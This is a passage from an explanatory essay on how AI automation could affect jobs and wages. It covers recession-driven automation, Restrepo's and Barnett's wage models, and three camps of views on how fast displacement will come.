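The two groups of workers could also want different things from government. During the delay, a builder might benefit from cheap legal advice and rising pay, and oppose higher taxes to support former accountants. When robots reached building sites, the builder would need the same support, but fewer people would have secure pay to tax. This argument is based on incentives and has little direct evidence behind it. Knowledge workers are a majority of the workforce, so they might instead win generous programmes that later protect builders too.

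### Recessions and other causes of sudden losses

The timing example assumes that job losses rise and fall smoothly, but firms may do much of their automating during recessions. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, studied US job advertisements before and after the recession of 2007 to 2009. In the cities it hit hardest, employers raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere did, especially for routine office jobs, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Investment in equipment also rose more in those cities.

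Employers did not relax their requirements once the economy recovered, as they should have if they had only been choosier because many people were applying. This lasting change and the extra investment suggest that firms had reorganised their work around new technology. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, Hershbein and Kahn concluded that more gradual change would still have required retraining, but "on a much smaller scale at any given time".

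In the timing example, a recession could greatly increase the number of people out of work. With a fifteen-year delay and 3 million people re-employed each year, that number peaks at 2 million. If a recession in the fifth year led firms to make all their remaining office job cuts at once and stopped re-employment for that year, it would jump to 11 million, even though the delay was still fifteen years.

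Murat Tasci, a JPMorgan economist, warned in August 2025 that the next recession could displace many workers in "non-routine cognitive" occupations, such as scientists, engineers, designers and lawyers. Earlier recessions mainly destroyed routine jobs in offices, factories and transport, and JPMorgan notes that these jobs took longer to recover each time. Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge of millions* (2025) links this pattern to the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008, after which output recovered much sooner than employment. Non-routine office workers usually led the recovery in jobs. Ma's *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (2025) puts their current share of jobs at nearly 45 percent, up from 30 percent in the early 1980s.

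Tasci also found it "ominous" that, for the first time, these workers made up a larger share of the unemployed than people from non-routine manual jobs, such as care and food preparation. This is weak evidence that these workers have become especially vulnerable, because there are so many more of them. Service occupations, which cover most of those manual jobs, account for about 16 percent of employment. If a group with 45 percent of jobs has as many unemployed people as a group with 16 percent, its unemployment rate is only about a third as high.

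International evidence also casts doubt on the idea that technology generally slows the recovery of employment after recessions. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) examined recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. GDP grew more slowly in the recoveries after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly, even in industries with many routine tasks or many jobs that robots could do.

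The United States was an exception. In the first two years of a recovery, employment there grew by more than five percentage points on average in the 1970s and 1980s, but by less than one point since the 1990s. Industries with many routine tasks had especially slow recoveries. Graetz and Michaels mention longer unemployment benefits and weaker unions as other possible causes. Their results make it seem less likely that a recession would speed up job losses everywhere, but they give little reason to expect the United States to avoid this. Their data also end long before generative AI.

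Competition could concentrate job losses in a short period even without a recession. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do, so none has a reason to wait. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income changes that incentive, because neither affects how much a firm saves by replacing one more worker.

A technical breakthrough could have the same effect. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) compares two ways AI could come to do all kinds of work. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can spare enough of it, and workers move to other tasks gradually. If computing power is plentiful and only the right software is missing, firms automate a task as soon as someone finds a method that works. Employment in that task then drops immediately, and pay can jump up or down.

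### When machines can do physical work too

Restrepo's model also describes what happens to pay after the delay. It assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, using robots for physical tasks, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, building homes and delivering goods, must keep expanding for the economy to grow. People value supplementary work (called "accessory work" in an earlier draft), such as hospitality and live performance, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

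In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. In both types of work, the cost of replacing the worker with a machine limits pay:

highest possible wage = price of computing power × amount needed to do the worker's job

If the computing power needed to do a cook's job costs $40,000 a year, including energy, no restaurant has to pay a cook more than that. This holds even if every restaurant still employs human cooks, because it would be worth switching to machines if wages were higher.

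The labour share of income then falls towards zero. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing power and the economy has another 100 units in data centres. Workers then receive half of total income. When data centres have 900 units, workers receive a tenth, and when they have 9,900, workers receive a hundredth. Their pay stays the same throughout, while the economy grows to 50 times its original size.

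During the transition, workers who do what machines can't yet do may earn a large premium because they are scarce. The cushioning argument predicts this kind of premium for builders and carers. It disappears at once when software makes the last of a worker's tasks automatable, so a longer delay gives physical workers more time to save. If a worker on $50,000 received the 34 percent pay rise in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and saved all of the increase, the savings before tax would be about $85,000 after five years and $255,000 after fifteen.

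Matthew Barnett reaches a bleaker conclusion for the research group Epoch AI. Total output in his basic model depends on technology (A), labour (L) and capital such as machines and buildings (K):

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

AI that can do any job acts like a huge increase in labour. If production also needs land, and the supply of land is fixed, the exponents on labour (a) and capital (b) add up to less than 1, and wages fall even when labour and capital grow at the same rate. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. If AI makes the supply of labour ten times as large and capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by 21 percent. If capital doesn't grow, they fall by 60 percent.

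Better technology can prevent this. In the first case, A would have to rise by only 26 percent to keep wages where they were, which seems modest for an economy with ten times as much labour, much of it available for research. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) accepts that wages could keep rising for many years after such AI is in wide use. He expects them to fall later, when technology approaches physical limits and land and energy become the main constraints. His guess, which does not come from the model, is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will drop below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100 years.

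When only people do the work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers who can't afford food die and labour becomes scarcer. AI removes this limit because it needs only hardware and energy. Barnett also argues that although people may always find some kind of work because they are relatively better at something, that work won't necessarily pay enough to live on.

Restrepo gives a stronger reply, which is that total wages in a competitive economy can't fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving them there would raise total output. That would mean the market had been using their labour badly, which a competitive market wouldn't do. Some workers could still lose a great deal while others gained.

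This argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid its members for both. Restrepo accepts that total wages could then fall, but thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help produce more energy and make more land usable. He adds that wages and income from land combined would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns land much more than a cook who rents a flat. Barnett's forecast covers only wages, and he points out that people could still live well on dividends or government payments.

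### Three views on the pace of change

Tawil sorts the main views about AI and jobs into three camps. The camps disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how quickly new jobs will appear.

| Camp | Examples | Expected pace | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek | AI replaces much white-collar labour within about a decade | Too few, or too late |
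| The patient | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu | AI spreads over several decades | A moderate number, as workers move to supervising AI and related tasks |
| The excited | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor | Views differ | More than AI eliminates |

In the timing example, the alarmed expect fast job losses and slow re-employment, so the delay matters most if they are right. The patient expect job losses slow enough for the economy to absorb even without a delay between office and physical work. The excited expect high re-employment, as in the bottom row of the table. Among the excited, Autor is more cautious than the two investors and calls his hopeful account an argument about what is possible.

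People who are alarmed can point to hand-weaving, where wages and jobs collapsed after mechanised looms spread in the nineteenth century. Those who are patient can point to factories, which took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. Those who are excited can cite a study of Finnish firms between 1994 and 2018, which found that firms adopting new industrial machines increased employment by 23 percent, often because they used the machines to make new products. However, the growing firms may have taken business from competitors, who then employed fewer people.

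The classification includes little about the delay itself. According to Tawil, some jobs, including building and food service, will probably be safe for now even if AI replaces office staff quickly. Those who are alarmed fear that machines could take over such work soon afterwards if AI keeps improving fast.

Each camp could also be right in turn. Slow adoption might make the patient camp look right for years, until a breakthrough removed the main obstacles and job losses came all at once. The delay would help displaced workers only if governments and employers had used it to prepare, because the job openings from those years would be gone. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* describes a May 2026 poll in which almost two-thirds of the US economists asked, weighted by their confidence, were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment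 in advanced countries over the next ten years.
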